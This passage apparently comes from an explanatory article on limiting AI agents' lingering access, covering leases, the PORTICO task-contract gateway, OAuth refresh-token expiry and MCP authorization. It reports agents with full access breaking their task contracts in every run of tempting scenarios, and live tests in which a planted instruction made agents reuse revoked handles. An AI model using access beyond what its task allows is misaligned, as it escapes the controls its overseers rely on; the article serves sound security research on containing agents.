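A lease gives a program a right that lapses after a fixed period unless something renews it. The regular message that renews a lease is called a heartbeat. Leases predate AI agents, and Santos-Grueiro cites a 1989 paper by Gray and Cheriton on using them to keep copies of files consistent.

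For example, the finance system might give the invoice agent access for ten minutes at a time and renew it whenever the agent's machine sends a heartbeat, which it does every five minutes. If the team deletes the machine at noon, the last heartbeat will have arrived between 11:55 and 12:00, so the access will end between 12:05 and 12:10 even if nobody remembers to revoke the key.

The lease would not stop the forgotten schedule, because the machine still running the agent would keep sending heartbeats, which show only that a process is running. The company could instead have the system that assigns incoming invoices send the heartbeats, and only while it was sending invoices to the agent. When the company redirected the invoices to the accounting firm on 1 March, the heartbeats would stop, the lease would expire, and the agent would lose its access within minutes.

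This comes close to expiry by purpose, but it works only where a system tracks the work. For example, if a nightly report goes to a closed department, there may be no system that records whether anyone reads it.

### PORTICO and "lingering authority"

Software can detect the end of a task more easily than the end of a purpose. Kolhe imagines an auditor asking why an agent read customer data on day 45 when its task had ended on day 10. "The OAuth token was valid for 90 days" is a poor answer. Kolhe would have the token revoked automatically on day 10.

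Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO does this within a coding task. His June 2026 paper uses the term "lingering authority" for temporary access that an agent can still use after the piece of work that justified it has ended.

PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools and checks every request against a written task contract. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what further access it may request, which events end that access, and what is always forbidden.

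In the paper's main example, the agent adds an optional timeout setting to a program. It first edits the file that defines the program's interface, then a second file that handles serialization (converting data into a form that can be stored or sent).

1. At the start, the agent can use the interface file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. The agent tries to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
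3. The agent requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO gives the agent handles, which are references that work only for this file and this grant.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's list of tools.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

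The agent may still have the file's name after step 5, but it can no longer open the file. It cannot keep the grant open by claiming that the work is unfinished, because PORTICO closes grants on evidence from outside the model, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started, a new phase in the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person.

### The comparison with a system that does not revoke

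Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of closing grants by comparing PORTICO with a system that starts with the same access and makes the same grants at the same moments, but never closes them. The agent in the main experiments ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, an openly available model.

| Test | PORTICO | System that does not revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuse of a closed grant | Rejected 10 of 10 | Permitted 10 of 10 |
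| Forbidden writes with an old handle, in scripted tests | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out |

Six further tests with a live model covered network requests and changes to files and the version-control system. The result was again 0 of 6 against 6 of 6.

The results are this clear-cut because the second system lacks the one step that would refuse a late request. They confirm that PORTICO works as designed, but they don't show how often an agent would reuse old access on its own, since the researcher planted an instruction to do so in the live tests. The samples are also small, and repeated runs of the same task under the same settings are not independent, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges.

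In other experiments in the paper, violations depended heavily on whether the task tempted the agent to break its contract. In 17 scenarios with forbidden resources placed within reach, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run, while PORTICO recorded no violations in 85 runs. But on 14 tasks in real open-source projects, all six systems finished every task without a violation, including the one that gave the agent full access. These experiments also used the same contracts to set the rules and to score violations, so an action that a contract wrongly allowed would not have counted as a violation.

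Hiding old tools from the agent seems to matter less than checking its requests. Another version of the system let the agent propose a much wider range of actions but still checked each handle. It also carried out no forbidden actions in the six tests with a live model. PORTICO had to block fewer forbidden requests than this version in one set of tasks (67 vs. 84) but more in another (48 vs. 39).

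### What PORTICO depends on

PORTICO works only if every request passes through it, because it cannot control commands that reach the network another way. It also needs an accurate catalogue of what each tool does. It must process requests one at a time or recheck each handle immediately before the action. Otherwise, an action it permitted just before closing a grant could still take effect afterwards.

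PORTICO's decisions also depend on the task contract. Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering the contract for the timeout task. When he removed the entry for the serialization file, PORTICO blocked legitimate work. When he made the file available from the start, PORTICO had no temporary grant to close. When he wrongly allowed access to the packaging notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. He did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

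A version for the invoice agent could open a grant when an invoice arrives and close it when the agent approves or rejects that invoice. By the evening of 1 March, the agent might have no open grants. But if one supplier's invoices still reached the old address, each would open a new grant, because the contract that allows this would be a standing right that remains in force until somebody withdraws it.

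Closing grants automatically is harder when agents pass their access on, because the system must record which grants depend on which, as the data-export example from Choi and colleagues showed. According to their theory, a system with one permission and 100 agents needs about 100 bits of memory if nobody ever withdraws a grant, and about 10,000 bits under one common rule for withdrawing them. Even the larger amount is little more than a kilobyte, so the hard part is recording every grant correctly rather than storing the records.

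### What the OAuth and MCP texts provide

OAuth 2.0 doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire, describing them only as "typically long-lasting". *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from the OAuth working group, proposes a way for issuers to tell applications how long a refresh token can go unused before it stops working, and when the user's authorization ends. No refresh token may outlast that authorization.

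In Watson's example, the user grants access for 10 days and the application has to refresh at least every 7 days:

| Day of refresh | Time until the token lapses if unused | Time until the authorization ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first token) | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

If the application instead leaves its first token unused for 8 days, the issuer refuses the token, even though the user's authorization has 2 days left.

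The timeout works like a lease. It cuts off a deleted program, but a forgotten schedule can keep refreshing its access. The end of the authorization stops the schedule too, on day 10, however often it has refreshed. Someone has to choose that date in advance, but the draft doesn't require one, so issuers can grant access with no end date or with one ten years away. The draft, dated 8 May 2026, is still a work in progress.

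Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, sets out MCP's authorization rules, and WorkOS describes it as current in September. Tool servers that use these rules must reject expired tokens and accept only tokens issued for them. However, authorization is optional in MCP. A tool server that communicates with an agent on the same machine without using a network connection should instead take its credentials from its environment. In practice, those are often long-lived keys in a configuration file.

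The issuer decides whether an agent's client software receives a refresh token. The client can request one through a permission called offline_access, which a Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal describes as expressing "a client's desire for long-lived access". MCP also warns that clients describe themselves, so a malicious one could claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access. Issuers may add their own checks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the July text clarifies the use of refresh tokens because agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems.

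Permissions under MCP also tend to accumulate. Suppose an agent that can read files needs to save one report. The server refuses the request and names the missing permission. The client is then supposed to request a new token that includes this permission and all those it requested earlier, so that it keeps the access it needs for other work. After saving the report, the agent can still write files. PORTICO would end that access when the task ended. Santos-Grueiro has released a version of PORTICO as an MCP tool server, but he tested only whether it follows the protocol.

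### Outages, fixed keys and busy issuers

Expiry can also cut off a program that is still needed. A network administrator in 1Password's survey blamed a major outage the previous quarter on an AI agent's expired credential. The agent was probably still needed when the credential expired.

Watson expects such interruptions to affect mainly programs that run in the background, such as a travel app that reads a user's inbox, because nobody is present to consent again. He suggests that applications warn users before access ends, and that issuers let users extend it from a settings page. South describes an agent that sets up accounts and equipment for a new employee over several days or weeks. The agent cannot rely on a token that expires when one person's login session ends, so it needs a lasting identity of its own, which somebody must later retire.

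Closing access by task has the same drawback. In additional tests on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task contract and model setup, while a system that did not revoke access completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model did not request access. Such failures give engineers good reason to extend access, which also lets stale access persist longer.

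Some services offer only fixed API keys. South suggests putting a gateway in front of these services that accepts a short-lived token from the agent and exchanges it for the fixed key. The agent never receives the key, so the company can cut off one agent without replacing the key. But the key still works for anyone who copies it from the gateway, and it becomes stale if the company retires the last agent that uses it without revoking it.

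Short lifetimes also make programs depend more on the issuer. A company with 10,000 agents needs 240,000 tokens a day if each lasts an hour, or about three a second. With 15-minute tokens it needs about eleven a second, which is still manageable. An issuer outage is the greater danger. If the issuer fails for 30 minutes and agents renew their tokens only at the last moment, half of the agents with one-hour tokens and all of those with 15-minute tokens lose access before it recovers.

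Asking the issuer for a new, narrower token whenever one agent passes work to another also takes time. South describes token formats that let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer. This avoids the delay, but if the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to invalidate the copies immediately.
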